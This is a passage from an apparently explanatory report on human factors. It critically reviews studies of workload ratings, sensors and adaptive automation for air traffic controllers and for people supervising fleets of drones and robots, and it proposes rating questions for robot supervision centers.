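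The Maastricht controllers said that in heavy traffic, people lose the picture in stages. They fall a few steps behind, plan less far ahead and begin to miss calls. A rating given every two minutes could rise during this time. In light traffic, the loss is more sudden, which leaves less time for a warning. One controller recalled relaxing with a colleague and eating a sandwich after a task seemed finished. Both of them forgot about an aircraft.

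Low workload also changed how some controllers worked. They told Edwards and colleagues that they let problems develop for longer, kept a smaller safety margin or even tried to create more complicated situations because they were bored. A center could treat the lowest ISA rating, as well as the highest, as a warning. But if people spend much of a quiet shift at level 1, this would produce many warnings, and the rating wouldn't show when attention had lapsed.

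Monitoring is the clearest case where ratings could mislead a center that supervises robots. Willems and Truitt found lower workload ratings and poorer awareness when controllers only watched the traffic. An aircraft arrived about every two minutes in light traffic and every minute in heavy traffic, and the controllers gave an ATWIT rating every five minutes. Their ratings averaged about 6 out of 10 when they controlled heavy traffic. Ratings tended to rise during the half hour when controllers were actively controlling traffic, but stayed flat when they were monitoring it.

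The researchers also timed how long controllers took to pick up the phone before each question about the traffic. In heavy traffic, controllers picked up sooner when they were monitoring, which would normally suggest they had more time to spare. But they then took about twice as long to answer questions about the present traffic as in any other condition. After the runs, they matched fewer aircraft labels to the correct positions when they had been monitoring.

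A supervisor who sent help to the people with the highest ratings would have helped those controlling heavy traffic, even though they answered questions about it as quickly as they did in light traffic. The people monitoring heavy traffic had the poorest awareness, but their low ratings and quick responses to the phone would have made them seem the least in need of help. Durso and colleagues also found that a quick response was not always a good sign. Controllers who picked up the phone more slowly in one simulation had noticed more of the mistakes researchers had planted in another, though only 12 people took part.

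Willems and Truitt measured awareness rather than errors. In the monitoring runs, they replayed traffic that an expert had controlled, so there were no conflicts for the controllers to miss. The controllers may also have answered more slowly because they had not given the instructions themselves and had to look up where each aircraft was. But the results fit those of Edwards and colleagues, whose participants gave their lowest workload ratings and took longest to detect conflicts when detecting them was their only task. Neither study involved robots, but a person who watches several robots and rarely steps in has a similar task.

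### How often a high rating would be a false alarm

Even if ratings rise before errors, most high ratings will not be followed by an error, because errors are rare. Suppose that in 20,000 five-minute intervals there are two errors and 1,000 top ratings, and that one of the errors happens in an interval with a top rating. If each top rating sets off an alarm, 999 of the 1,000 alarms will be false.

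By the same figures, an error is much more likely when someone gives the top rating. The risk is then 1 in 1,000, which is ten times the average of 1 in 10,000 and 19 times the risk in the other intervals, 1 in 19,000. A researcher could therefore truthfully report that top ratings are strongly linked to errors, even though a supervisor could rightly complain that nearly all the alarms are false.

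The number of alarms for each error that they catch is:

Alarms per error caught = share of intervals with an alarm / (error rate × share of errors caught)

In the example, this is 0.05 / (0.0001 × 0.5) = 1,000. The table shows what happens under other assumptions, with the error rate still at 1 in 10,000. The last row uses Pfleiderer and colleagues' results for high-altitude sectors.

| Warning | Intervals with an alarm | Errors caught | Alarms per error caught | Risk compared with average |
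|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top rating, as in the example | 5% | 50% | 1,000 | 10 times |
| Top rating catches every error | 5% | 100% | 500 | 20 times |
| Top rating is ten times rarer | 0.5% | 50% | 100 | 100 times |
| Traffic formula | 19% | 76% | 2,500 | 4 times |

Catching every error would only halve the number of alarms per error. Raising fewer alarms helps more, if they still catch as many errors. The traffic formula correctly classified 79% of the high-altitude samples, half of which were errors. In real work, where nearly every interval is routine, it would raise about 2,500 alarms for each error it caught.

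The assumption that half of errors come with a top rating is also generous. In the events that Schroeder and Nye studied, investigators gave the top complexity rating to 8%. Complexity is not the same as workload, but if 8% of errors came with a top workload rating and 5% of all intervals had one, an error would be 1.6 times as likely as average in a top-rated interval. There would be 6,250 alarms for each error caught.

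Errors may also be rarer than 1 in 10,000 intervals. In 1993, US en route centers recorded 430 operational errors while handling 37.17 million aircraft, or about one error per 86,000 aircraft, according to Endsley and Rodgers. A controller handling 40 aircraft an hour would take about 2,200 hours, or 26,000 five-minute intervals, to handle that many. The real number of intervals per error is probably higher, because most flights pass through several sectors and take up time from a controller in each. A center that supervises robots would have to define an error and then find its own rate.

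In the example, one person would set off about five alarms in an eight-hour shift (5% of 96 intervals). It would take about 208 shifts, or roughly a working year, to reach the 1,000 alarms that include one error. Whether to respond to every alarm depends on how much each response disrupts the work. Holding back new requests for five minutes might be worthwhile when the risk is ten times as high, even if it is almost always unnecessary.

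A large center could check its own ratings. With 20 people at work, it would record 100,000 intervals in about 52 eight-hour shifts, and about ten errors if the rate in the example is right. For each error, it could look up the last rating the person gave beforehand. If top ratings were unrelated to errors, they would probably come before none or one of the ten, so finding them before five would be good evidence that ratings rise before errors.

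Ten errors would not be enough to show whether ratings add anything to traffic data, because the center would have to divide them by level of traffic. The center could look at more frequent problems, such as late responses or instructions that someone had to correct, although these may not have the same causes as serious errors. It should collect this record before it starts sending help in response to ratings. After that, help will prevent some of the errors that would have followed high ratings, so the ratings will seem to give less warning than they do.

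## Collecting ratings from people who supervise robots

The drone delivery company Wing let researchers question its pilots while each supervised dozens of simulated drones. The pilots rated their workload every few minutes, much as controllers do with ISA or ATWIT, and wore sensors that gave a second estimate of workload. Adams, Sanchez and colleagues (2024) reported the results in *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation*. OSU is Oregon State University, and a PIC is a pilot in command, the person responsible for a flight.

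### Six pilots and up to 96 drones

Six Wing pilots each worked two one-hour trials on the same day. One screen showed the drones and a line of text about the weather. The other showed crewed aircraft in the area and a chat channel. The drones served an area of 37 by 20 miles around Dallas and Fort Worth, and they took off, delivered packages and returned to their launch sites without help. The pilot's main decision was whether to pause the system, which would stop more drones from taking off.

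In the first trial, each pilot had about 30 drones in the air. Three pilots had drones from 10 launch sites and three had drones from 24. In the second trial, all six had drones from 24 sites, with 76 in the air on average and 96 at most.

Every trial had the same six ten-minute periods. The first, third and fifth were uneventful. In the second period a crewed aircraft came near the drones, and in the fourth period two did. The pilots had to watch these aircraft, but the researchers did not expect them to pause deliveries. In the sixth period the weather turned bad enough to warrant a pause.

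Three and six minutes into each period, the pilots rated their cognitive, visual, speech, auditory, gross motor, fine motor and tactile workload from 1 (exceptionally low) to 7 (exceptionally high). The researchers added up the seven ratings and expressed the sum as a percentage of 49, the highest possible total. Meanwhile, an algorithm used recordings of the pilots' heartbeat, breathing, eyes, voice and forearm muscles to estimate workload on a scale from 0 to 100. Estimates below 20 counted as underload, and estimates of 60 or more counted as overload.

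| Trial | Average number of drones in the air | Self-rating score | Sensor estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, 10 launch sites | 27 | 23.98 | 28.51 |
| First, 24 launch sites | 31 | 20.8 | 29.39 |
| Second, 24 launch sites | 76 | 18.43 | 29.21 |

Adams and colleagues concluded that increasing the number of drones did not raise workload or harm performance. They wrote that the results "debunk the traditional theory" that more drones make a pilot perform worse.

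### Testing the conclusion

Every pilot was given the larger number of drones second, after an hour of practice. This order matters because both measures fell during the first trial. The table shows averages across the two groups of pilots in the first trial.

| Period | Self-rating, first trial | Self-rating, second trial | Sensors, first trial | Sensors, second trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Uneventful | 28.1 | 18.4 | 32.9 | 30.7 |
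| 2. One aircraft | 24.8 | 18.5 | 31.6 | 30.4 |
| 3. Uneventful | 21.3 | 18.4 | 27.2 | 28.6 |
| 4. Two aircraft | 21.3 | 18.4 | 27.3 | 27.2 |
| 5. Uneventful | 19.7 | 18.0 | 24.9 | 27.7 |
| 6. Bad weather | 20.8 | 19.0 | 28.5 | 30.5 |

Many of the pilots said the first period felt harder because they didn't know what to expect. By the end of the first hour, their ratings had dropped most of the way to the level of the second trial. The lower score with 76 drones is therefore probably a result of practice.

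Practice could also have hidden an effect of the extra drones. In the third, fifth and sixth periods, the sensor estimates were one to three points higher with more drones. If practice lowered the estimates while the extra drones raised them, the averages for the whole hour could be equal. These differences are small and come from only six people, so they are weak evidence of an effect, but the study's design can't rule one out. Half the pilots should have started with the larger number of drones.

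Another problem is that the self-ratings in the second trial were close to the lowest possible score, which is 7/49, or 14.3%, for a pilot who answers 1 to everything. The second trial's score of 18.43% corresponds to an average answer of 1.29 out of 7. For five of the seven components, the average and spread of the ratings are exactly what they would be if five pilots always answered 1 and the sixth always answered 2.

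This is a floor effect: the ratings are so crowded at the bottom of the scale that real differences no longer show. The low scores suggest that the pilots did not feel overloaded, but they can't show that 76 drones were as easy as 30, because a pilot might rate both workloads a 1. For the same reason, the sum of the seven ratings changed by only half a point between the easiest and hardest periods of the second trial.

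Adding the seven components makes the score even less sensitive. A pilot sitting at a desk has little reason to rate gross motor workload above 1, however busy she is. If she rated cognitive and visual workload at 7 and the other five components at 1, her score would be 19 / 49, or 39%. This is well within the normal range on the scale the researchers used for the sensors, although she would have reported the highest cognitive and visual workload the questionnaire allows.

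The ratings also came too early to capture some of the events. In the second period of the many-drone trial, the crewed aircraft appeared after 176 seconds on average, only four seconds before the first rating. In the fourth period, the second aircraft appeared about half a minute before the last rating. The sensor estimates rose slightly with the number of drones in that period, but mostly in its later minutes, when the pilots had probably given their last rating.

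### How well the pilots were following events

Adams and colleagues also asked three questions in each period to test situation awareness, and the pilots answered more than 92% of them correctly. However, many of the questions were easy. One asked which aircraft was behaving most erratically, and in four of the six periods the researchers accepted any aircraft on the display. The other two asked whether the pilot expected to change the system's status or its ability to operate in the next few minutes. The right answer was always "no" except in bad weather. A pilot who named any aircraft and always answered "no" would have got at least 14 of the 18 questions right.

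The weather questions were a better test, and the pilots did worse on them. In the first trial, four of the six answered wrongly two minutes after the weather changed, apparently because they had not noticed the change. Three were still wrong at minute 8. The researchers had told the pilots roughly when to expect a new weather report, but thought their briefings had also affected the results. In the second trial, only one pilot got a weather question wrong.

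While most of the pilots were failing to notice the weather, the average self-rating was 20.8, slightly higher than in the quiet period before. A supervisor would not have found that score unusual. This fits the earlier finding that controllers who only monitor traffic can have poor awareness and still give low ratings.

The questions may have kept the pilots alert. Each hour, they gave 84 component ratings and answered 18 questions about awareness, and they were interrupted about every two minutes. Adams and colleagues attribute the pilots' speech and hearing workload to answering these questions. A pilot with nothing to do on a real shift would have much less to keep them awake.

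The study supports the narrower conclusion that a trained pilot can supervise about 76 highly automated drones for an hour without feeling overloaded. It can't show whether the ratings would have warned of overload, because none occurred. The researchers intended it as a baseline and planned a second phase with conditions more likely to affect pilots, such as larger and more varied areas. No results from that phase appear to be public. *Workload Modeling for 1:N UAS Delivery Operations* (Mallampati, Bhagat Smith and colleagues, 2025), a short follow-up, modeled the supervision of a large delivery fleet. The number of drones had a small effect on workload, while other visual and cognitive demands seemed to matter more.

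### Asking swarm commanders aloud

The Wing pilots rarely had to do anything to a drone, but in field exercises run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, one commander had to direct a swarm of flying and driving robots through a mock town. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) reports the workload of two such commanders, measured at Fort Campbell in November 2021. They took turns using a virtual-reality headset to follow the robots and give orders, such as to survey a building.

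About every ten minutes, a researcher sitting at the same table asked the commander to rate five components of workload, along with stress and fatigue, from 1 to 7. To disturb the commander less, the researcher eventually said only the commander's name and one word, such as "cognitive".

The commanders' overall self-ratings averaged 33, and the sensor estimates averaged 46.6. No evidence shows that a point means the same on both scales, so these figures don't establish that the commanders underrated their workload by 14 points. The 33 is also not comparable with the Wing scores, because an answer of 1 became a score of 1 in the swarm study and 14.3 in the Wing study. The commanders' average answer was about 2.9 out of 7. On the commanders' scale, the Wing pilots' 18.43 would have been about 6.

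A more useful test is whether the self-ratings and the sensor estimates rose and fell together. On November 16, important visitors watched the first 35 minutes of a two-hour shift, and the commander tried to keep as many of the 91 real robots active as possible. When robots blocked each other's paths, the commander stepped in earlier than usual instead of waiting for them to clear the way themselves. The sensor estimates averaged 54.9 while the visitors watched and 48.9 afterwards.

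The self-ratings did not follow this pattern. The four ratings from the visit averaged 41.9, and the nine later ones averaged 46.7. Excluding the first rating, which came seconds before the robots launched, raises the average for the visit only to 45.3. Adams and colleagues described the ratings during the visit as quite low for the amount of work the commander was doing.

The sensor readings and the commander's self-rating differed most clearly at 10:43, when the commander was trying to work out which robots were still active and which needed new batteries. The sensors showed the start of the shift's longest overload, which lasted more than three and a half minutes, but the commander's self-rating was 39.0, the lowest since the launch.

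The sensors may have been wrong, though. The commander rated stress at 6 out of 7 early in the visit, and stress affects the heart and breathing. At times the algorithm estimated very high physical workload, although the commander was not moving enough to explain it. The commander's fatigue ratings rose from 2 to 5 during the shift, which could explain why the workload ratings stayed up after the visitors left.

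The next day, strong winds and a failing radio network kept the robots on the ground early in one shift. The sensor estimate for the whole shift was 50.3, almost the same as the day before, but the same commander's self-ratings averaged 32.7, down from 43.9. Dealing with equipment that doesn't work can also take effort. A count of active robots would have missed that effort, and the self-ratings may have missed it too.

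Both commanders had been on the project team for four years, so they were unusually experienced and had an interest in showing that one person could do the job. The results show that one person can direct such a swarm, but they give little reason to rely on self-ratings to identify when that person's workload is highest.

### Why four aircraft can be harder than 76

Oregon State University's *Drones for disaster response* describes another simulation at the university, in which certified pilots supervised just four large uncrewed aircraft fighting a wildfire. The pilots also answered radio instructions from an "air boss", listened to other pilots and kept their aircraft away from others. They rated the same seven components as the Wing pilots. They managed the four aircraft successfully, but their performance got worse when they had to avoid other aircraft, especially two that arrived at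 the same time from distant places.

*A Queuing Theory Approach to Pilot-Controller Coordination for m:N Operations* (Saephan and Sadler, 2025) describes an experiment with simulated air taxis in which the radio was also the main source of work. Twelve licensed pilots each managed either four or twelve air taxis flying between San Jose and San Francisco. A northbound flight needed seven calls to air traffic control. With twelve aircraft, the pilots' NASA-TLX scores after the trial were near the top of the scale and significantly higher than with four. Workload did not differ significantly whether the pilots used voice, text messages or both.

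The m:N working group, which NASA sponsors and the company Aptima helps run, is named for m people sharing N aircraft. According to Aptima's *m:N Working Group Meeting Summary* (2025), Adams said at the group's July 2025 meeting that communication requirements, not the number of drones, drove the changes in workload and performance. Aptima's *NASA Ames March meeting continues progress to integrate unmanned aircraft systems* (2026) repeated the point but restricted it to the operations studied. Aptima's lead researcher, Samantha Emerson, added that the limit on the number of drones also depends on other air traffic, the size of the area and the person's role.

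The 2026 statement added no new data, so it is not a second independent finding. The Wing trials can't show that communication matters, because the pilots did not talk to staff at the launch sites and never clicked on the chat channel. The wildfire and air-taxi simulations fit the claim better, but in the air-taxi experiment the number of calls rose with the number of aircraft, so the results don't separate the effects of the two.

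In slides for NASA, however, Sadler and Brandt cite an older study, by Fern and colleagues in 2018, in which controlling several drones raised workload considerably and reduced situation awareness. Both findings can be true if a robot adds to taskload only through the work it creates for its supervisor. Each of Wing's drones created almost no work, while each air taxi required several radio calls. A center should therefore be careful about copying another company's ratio of people to robots, because that company's robots may need help much more or less often.

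### When requests start to wait

Saephan and Sadler treated radio calls as a queue in which one person handles one task at a time. They first calculated the share of time the person is busy, which is the number of tasks per minute multiplied by the minutes each takes. If tasks arrive at random and their lengths vary in a particular random way (an exponential distribution), the average wait before the person starts a task is:

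Average wait = average time per task × busy share / (1 − busy share)

The calls took 13.6 seconds on average when pilots had twelve aircraft. Putting this into the formula gives the following results.

| Calls per minute | Share of time busy | Average wait | Average number of calls waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 40% | 9 seconds | 0.3 |
| 3.1 | 70% | 32 seconds | 1.6 |
| 4.0 | 90% | 122 seconds | 8.1 |

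Going from 3.1 to 4.0 calls a minute adds less than a third to the work but makes the average wait almost four times as long. A person who is comfortable at three calls a minute could have a long queue soon after the rate rises to four, and her last rating might not predict it. Saephan and Sadler cite earlier studies in which people who supervised several drones performed worse when they were busy more than 70% or less than 40% of the time.

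The model is only approximate. Requests from robots often come in bursts, for example when one closed road blocks several cars, and a burst creates a longer queue than the formula predicts. Some requests also can't safely wait, so a supervisor needs to know which ones are urgent as well as how many are waiting.

### Ratings after the number of robots changes

In robot centers, the number of robots a person supervises can change within minutes. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) tested how such changes affect workload ratings. Thirty-four people watched seven-second clips of colored drones crossing a screen. One drone disappeared during each clip, and the viewers then named its color and rated their workload from 1 to 7.

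Compared with when they saw the same number of drones twice in a row, people tended to rate their workload the same or higher when a swarm had two fewer drones than the one before, and the same or lower when it had two more. The pattern was similar for changes of four drones but faded for changes of eight or more. Hunt and colleagues suggested that some workload lingers after a small reduction, while a large change resets it.

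A simpler explanation is that people partly repeat their last answer. Someone who has just rated her workload as 5 with 12 drones may see little reason to change her rating when the next clip has 10. If the next clip has only 4, the difference is obvious and she reconsiders. Her effort could have changed immediately in both cases.

The evidence is also weak. Hunt and colleagues described the pattern from averages and standard errors, without significance tests. They predicted that larger changes in the number of drones would move ratings further from those given when the number stayed the same. The differences shrank instead, but Hunt and colleagues counted this as support for the prediction. Watching a seven-second clip is also very different from supervising robots for a shift.

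Still, a center should expect ratings to lag somewhat behind changes in workload. If an operator presses 4, and presses 4 again after a supervisor takes away two of her robots, the change may have helped anyway. It would be better to look at her next few ratings and at how many requests are waiting.

### Rules and company disclosures

US regulations for small drones forbid one person from operating several at a time, although companies can ask the FAA for a waiver. To prepare for changes to this rule, the FAA funded a project by the university alliance ASSURE. The final report, *Establish Pilot Proficiency Requirements* (2022), reviewed about 100 papers and found that researchers relied heavily on subjective measures, including NASA-TLX. None of the studies took place in the field with aircraft flying missions like those planned, and most participants had no aviation experience.

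ASSURE also built computer models of one person supervising up to 100 delivery drones. The team had planned a simulation with people as well, but dropped it in 2021. Such models need to be checked against people. For the Wing trials, Adams and colleagues built a model in which each additional drone added less workload than the one before. It predicted an average workload of 77.8 with about 30 drones and 91.8 with the larger number, both well into overload, while the sensor estimates were about 29.

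Some regulators already consider workload before they allow an operation. At the 2025 meeting, Andrew Hately of the European agency Eurocontrol said that the limit on flights depends on the expected workload, including when something goes wrong. The operator forecasts this workload in advance and, according to Aptima's account of the talk, nobody has to measure it during a shift. One person typically supervises four drones, and some operators have reached ten.

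Tim Beglau of the FAA told the same meeting that the agency had prepared a checklist for a forthcoming rule on flights beyond the operator's sight. The checklist drew on research into emergencies and how closely a person must monitor each aircraft. The panel of regulators also thought that people who supervise highly automated aircraft need regular tasks to maintain situation awareness. By this reasoning, a center could assign someone too few robots as well as too many. One of the working group's newer teams is developing measures of workload, performance and safety for testing such operations, according to Aptima's 2026 statement.

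The robotaxi and truck companies' replies to Senator Markey's office reveal little about workload during a shift. To judge whether workload ratings work in these companies' centers, outsiders would need to see the ratings alongside the number of requests, staff response times and staff mistakes.

### Questions that fit the job

A center that wants to use in-task probes should start by dropping questions whose answers can't change. The Wing researchers learned almost nothing from ratings of gross motor and tactile workload. A single workload question is quicker. The suggested wording below adapts ISA's five levels to the job, but a center would need to test it.

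| Button | Description for a robot supervisor |
|---|---|
| 5 | Requests are waiting and I have lost track of some of them |
| 4 | I am keeping up with requests but have stopped checking other robots |
| 3 | I am busy, and no request waits long |
| 2 | I get occasional requests and have plenty of time to check the robots |
| 1 | I have no requests and little to check |

The software can count waiting requests, so the question should cover what the count leaves out. For example, two people may each have three requests waiting. One knows that all three cars have stopped safely and presses 3. The other has not had time to look at any of them and presses 5. The second person needs help more. For remote assistants who only answer requests and do not monitor the robots, level 4 would need different wording, such as "I am answering requests without checking all the camera views".

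The center should ask about readiness to take over separately from workload, because someone with nothing to do may not be able to act quickly. It could ask, "If a robot needed you now, how quickly could you understand its situation?" People judge their own awareness poorly, so the center should compare their answers with how long they take to make a correct decision on the next request. If people who say they are ready respond no faster than those who say they aren't, the question isn't worth asking.

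An occasional factual question, such as which robot has been stopped longest, would be a better check. The answer should change often and be hard to guess. Most of the Wing questions were easy to guess because "no" was nearly always right. Factual questions also direct attention to whatever they ask about, so a center should vary them. Otherwise, people may learn to watch the stopped robots and neglect the rest.

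Boredom also needs its own question, because ISA's lowest level doesn't show how hard a person is working to stay alert. A center could ask, "How hard is it to keep your attention on the robots?" on a scale from 1 (easy) to 5 (very hard). Someone who presses 1 for workload may be fine if they also press 1 for attention, but may need a break or a more varied task if they press 5.

Asking all of this every two minutes would be too much. The center could ask the workload question at regular intervals and add one of the others at every third or fourth prompt. It could also ask for a workload rating just after someone finishes a request, and keep these ratings separate from the regular ones.

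Before using the ratings on real shifts, the center should try them in a simulator that includes quiet periods, periods of steady work and periods with more requests than one person can handle. If people press 1 or 2 when requests are piling up, the wording needs to change. If the center wants to compare workload for two different numbers of robots, half the group should start with the smaller number and half with the larger, so that practice doesn't make one number seem easier than the other.

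## Choosing the signal: self-ratings, task counts or body measurements

A center can use other signals alongside ratings. Its software already records when each request arrives and when someone deals with it, and sensors can record a person's heartbeat, eye movements, voice or brain activity. These signals differ in how delayed they are and what they miss.

| Signal | How it becomes a number | How fast it reacts | What it misses | Cost to the worker |
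|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rating | The person picks a level | At the next prompt | Overload that the person hasn't noticed or won't admit | An interruption at every prompt |
| Waiting requests | Software counts them | At once | How hard each request is, and the effort of watching | None |
| Share of time busy | Time spent on requests divided by time elapsed | Within a minute or two | Watching and thinking between requests | None |
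| Response time | Time from a request to the first action or correct decision | After the next request | Quiet periods, and quick but careless answers | Possible pressure to hurry |
| Body sensors | A program converts the recordings into an estimate | Seconds to minutes | The reason for a change, such as stress or movement | Equipment, calibration and loss of privacy |

### Counting the work

A count of waiting requests gives a ten-second confirmation the same weight as a two-minute problem, such as a blocked road. A center can instead add up the time that each type of request usually takes. Three confirmations then count as 30 seconds of work, while two confirmations and a blocked road count as 140 seconds.

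The share of time busy depends on the period over which the center calculates it. An assistant who handles four requests in five minutes and spends 40 seconds on each is busy for 160 of 300 seconds, or 53%. If requests then start to arrive without a break, her share over the last five minutes takes about 107 seconds to pass 70%, the level above which people performed worse in the studies that Saephan and Sadler cite. Her share over the last minute passes 70% after only 21 seconds. But a single 40-second request in an otherwise empty minute gives 67%, so the shorter period produces many brief, meaningless peaks.

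Both periods give a busy share of zero for someone who is carefully following a robot through a crowded street without touching the controls.

Response times are more useful when split into waiting time and handling time. If requests wait a long time but the assistant handles each one at her usual speed, there are too many requests. If each one takes her longer than usual to handle, the requests may be harder or she may be tired.

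Past staffing decisions can help show which counts matter. *Predicting Air Traffic Controller Workload from Eye-Tracking Data with Machine Learning*, by Lemetti, Meyer and colleagues, describes a 2017 study by Gianazza that treated splitting a sector as a sign of high workload and merging sectors as a sign of low workload. Gianazza's model predicted the right workload class about 82% of the time. This method needs no ratings or sensors, but it reproduces the supervisors' habits, including any tendency to split sectors too late.

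### SAHRTA: automating tasks when sensors indicate overload

SAHRTA, the Supervisory-Based Adaptive Human-Robot Teaming Architecture, uses a workload estimate to move tasks between a person and a machine. Heard, Fortune and Adams (2020), in *SAHRTA*, tested it with NASA's Multi-Attribute Task Battery, a simulation in which one person supervises a remotely piloted aircraft and has four tasks:

- **Tracking:** keeping a drifting circle on a target with a joystick.
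- **System monitoring:** resetting lights and gauges that go out of range.
- **Resource management:** keeping two fuel tanks at the right level by switching pumps on and off.
- **Communications:** answering radio requests aloud and changing the radio's frequency.

The researchers put each task on a separate screen and spread the screens out, so people had to walk between them. Sensors recorded heartbeat, breathing, posture and speech. Every five seconds, neural networks used the last 30 seconds of data to estimate each component of workload, and the program combined the estimates into an overall score from 0 to 62. Another network predicted the person's performance a minute later, on a scale from 0 to 1.

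SAHRTA automated every task the person wasn't currently doing if predicted performance fell below 0.70, or if three overall estimates in a row indicated overload. It returned the tasks if the prediction rose above 0.85, or if three estimates in a row indicated underload. The researchers required three estimates to stop the automation from repeatedly switching on and off. However, three consecutive estimates share 20 of their 30 seconds of data, so they are far from independent.

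SAHRTA also gave alerts by sound or on the screen, depending on whether the person's hearing or sight was less busy, and sometimes let people set the radio by speaking instead of using the mouse.

The pilot study had eighteen participants and switched among underload, normal load and overload every seven and a half minutes. Ten participants worked without SAHRTA. The other eight had both kinds of change for half the session and only one kind for the other half. The table shows the results during overload.

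| Task | No SAHRTA | Automation only | Communication only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking error, in pixels | 200 | 116 | 113 | 126 |
| Time with fuel levels in range | 68% | 93% | 99% | 61% |
| Lights and gauges reset within 15 seconds | 60% | 85% | 76% | 75% |
| Time to reset a light or gauge | 6.3 s | 4.5 s | 5.8 s | 5.7 s |
| Time to respond to the radio | 9.8 s | 5.1 s | 4.4 s | 3.5 s |

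SAHRTA improved nearly every result during overload. The exception was fuel, which people managed worse with both kinds of change than with neither. This is hard to explain if each kind helps by itself, and it may just be due to the small groups.

Results under normal load were more mixed. Tracking error fell from 141 pixels to between 88 and 120, and people reset at least 94% of lights and gauges in time, up from 79%. But they responded to the radio only a little faster, and with automation alone they took slightly longer to reset lights and gauges (5.6 seconds instead of 5.4). With both kinds of change, they again kept the fuel in range less of the time (76% instead of 79%).

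Estimated workload during overload was 39.8 with SAHRTA and 44.0 without it. The estimate relied partly on a model of the person's tasks, so automating tasks could lower it even if the person felt no relief. The people's own ratings are therefore better evidence. On a scale from 6 to 30, they averaged 15.2 during overload with SAHRTA and 18.7 without it, a statistically significant difference. NASA-TLX scores for the whole session were almost identical, at 60.2 and 60.0. During underload, SAHRTA gave people the tracking task back, but this barely raised their workload.

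The evidence that SAHRTA improves performance is weaker than it looks in the table. Heard and colleagues considered their prediction supported because the best result on each task came from one of the three versions of SAHRTA. Even if SAHRTA had no effect, one of its versions would have the best result of the four conditions three times out of four. The faster radio responses may also be partly artificial, because when people spoke to set the radio, the program detected only that they were speaking and assumed they had named the right radio and frequency.

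The study also doesn't show that sensors were necessary. Lights and gauges went out of range once a minute during underload, five times a minute during normal load and 20 times a minute during overload. A count of these events would have identified the overload periods without a chest strap or a neural network. A fair test would compare sensors with a count that triggered the same automation.

### A brain signal that changes the display

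In *Adaptive Automation Triggered by EEG-Based Mental Workload Index* (2016), Aricò, Borghini and colleagues used brain activity to decide when to change the radar displays of 12 student controllers. Each student wore a cap with nine wet electrodes that recorded the brain's electrical activity (EEG). The student first handled three minutes each of easy and hard traffic so that a program could find the brain rhythms that best distinguished the two. During the test, the program averaged its workload estimate over 30 seconds and turned on display aids when the average passed that student's own threshold.

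The aids hid non-critical alarms and irrelevant aircraft, highlighted the aircraft that was calling, and made collision alerts more noticeable. The students kept all their aircraft, so this was not load-shedding in the usual sense.

The aids came on more often in hard traffic than in easy traffic, and the students completed actions on the display faster when the aids were available (p = .045). In hard traffic, the EEG estimate was lower with the aids available. But a signal that triggers the aids is a poor test of whether they worked, because the aids might change the brain rhythms without making the job easier. NASA-TLX scores were also lower with the aids, but not significantly (p = .068). There were no runs with the aids always on, so the students may have been faster just because the display was better.

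A system can also use a brain signal to inform the person without changing the work. Maior and colleagues did this with lamps and a sensor that measures blood oxygen in the brain, and concluded that the signal followed taskload more closely than ISA did. The signal lags by a few seconds because blood flow takes time to change, and showing it to people helps only if they can do something about their workload.

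Underload may be a more important problem than overload for people who watch robots. In *Brain–Computer Interface-Based Adaptive Automation*, Di Flumeri, De Crescenzio and colleagues (2019) designed their brain-signal trigger for controllers who lose touch with mostly automated work.

### Help for people who miss changes

A program can check for signs that someone is missing things instead of estimating their workload. In *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles*, Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser (2009) had 16 young adults supervise a simulated drone and a ground robot in five-minute missions. The participants identified targets, helped the robot past obstacles, answered radio messages and reported when a symbol moved on a map.

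Each participant did the missions in three ways. In one, they identified all the targets themselves. In another, software took over target identification halfway through. In the third, the software took over only if the participant had noticed fewer than half of the first four map changes.

In the second half of the mission, people noticed 22.6% of map changes without the software, 42.9% when it always took over and 57.8% when it took over based on their performance. Their average workload ratings in those three conditions were 42.5, 32.5 and 23.8 out of 100. Parasuraman and colleagues concluded that help works better when it responds to the individual.

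However, nearly everyone fell below the threshold. The software took over in 60 of the 64 missions where takeover depended on performance, and it did so at the same point as in the missions where it always took over. People therefore got almost the same help in both, so the trigger can hardly explain the 15-percentage-point difference in the share of changes they noticed. The experiment is good evidence that the software helped, but it only weakly supports using performance to decide who gets that help.

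Four map changes are also too few to judge how well a person notices them. Someone who notices half of all changes in the long run has a 31% chance of noticing one or none of the next four. A center that used late responses or missed requests to decide when to send help would need to count more of them, which would delay the help.

### Letting people ask for help

None of these experiments used a self-rating as the trigger. Parasuraman and colleagues list five kinds of trigger: critical events, performance, body measurements, models of the person, and combinations of these. Aricò and colleagues list the first three. Neither list includes self-ratings. An experiment using them as a trigger may exist, but the evidence for sending help after a high rating is currently indirect.

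Researchers could run a simple test in a simulator. They could give people the same help in response to a high rating, a long queue or their own request, then compare how many serious problems each method prevented and how often the help was unnecessary.

Researchers call automation adaptable when people decide when to use it. Taylor (2013), in *What to Automate*, gives the example of an aircraft's autopilot. Perceptronics Solutions (2007) describes "delegation interfaces", which let someone who supervises drones hand tasks to the automation much as they would to a human subordinate. At the time, there was little research on how well this worked with drones.

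A help button would do the same for a robot center. It requires no effort from the worker until they need it, and pressing it clearly means they want help, whereas someone who presses 5 on a workload scale may be coping and want to be left alone. Workers can also press it for reasons that no sensor would detect, such as an unfamiliar type of request.

The button works only if people realize they need help and are willing to ask. The controller in Washington thought of asking and then didn't. The busiest people also have the least time to explain what they need, so one press should be enough to bring someone over. A regular rating prompt makes people consider their workload when they might not think to ask for help, so a center could offer both.

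### Predicting overload a few minutes ahead

Help takes time to arrive, so a forecast would be more useful than an estimate of current workload. *Human Supervisor Workload Prediction* (Giolando and Adams, 2026) used data from 64 people who worked on a similar version of the NASA simulation. Its program used sensor-based estimates of recent workload to predict workload one, two and four minutes ahead. The table shows how well the predictions of overall workload correlated with the values they were meant to match, for people whose data was not used to train the program.

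| Time ahead | Assuming no change | Using the last 30 seconds | Using the last 2 minutes | Using the last 4 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | .54 | .62 | .68 | .70 |
| 2 minutes | .40 | .51 | .57 | .58 |
| 4 minutes | .14 | .28 | .33 | .62 |

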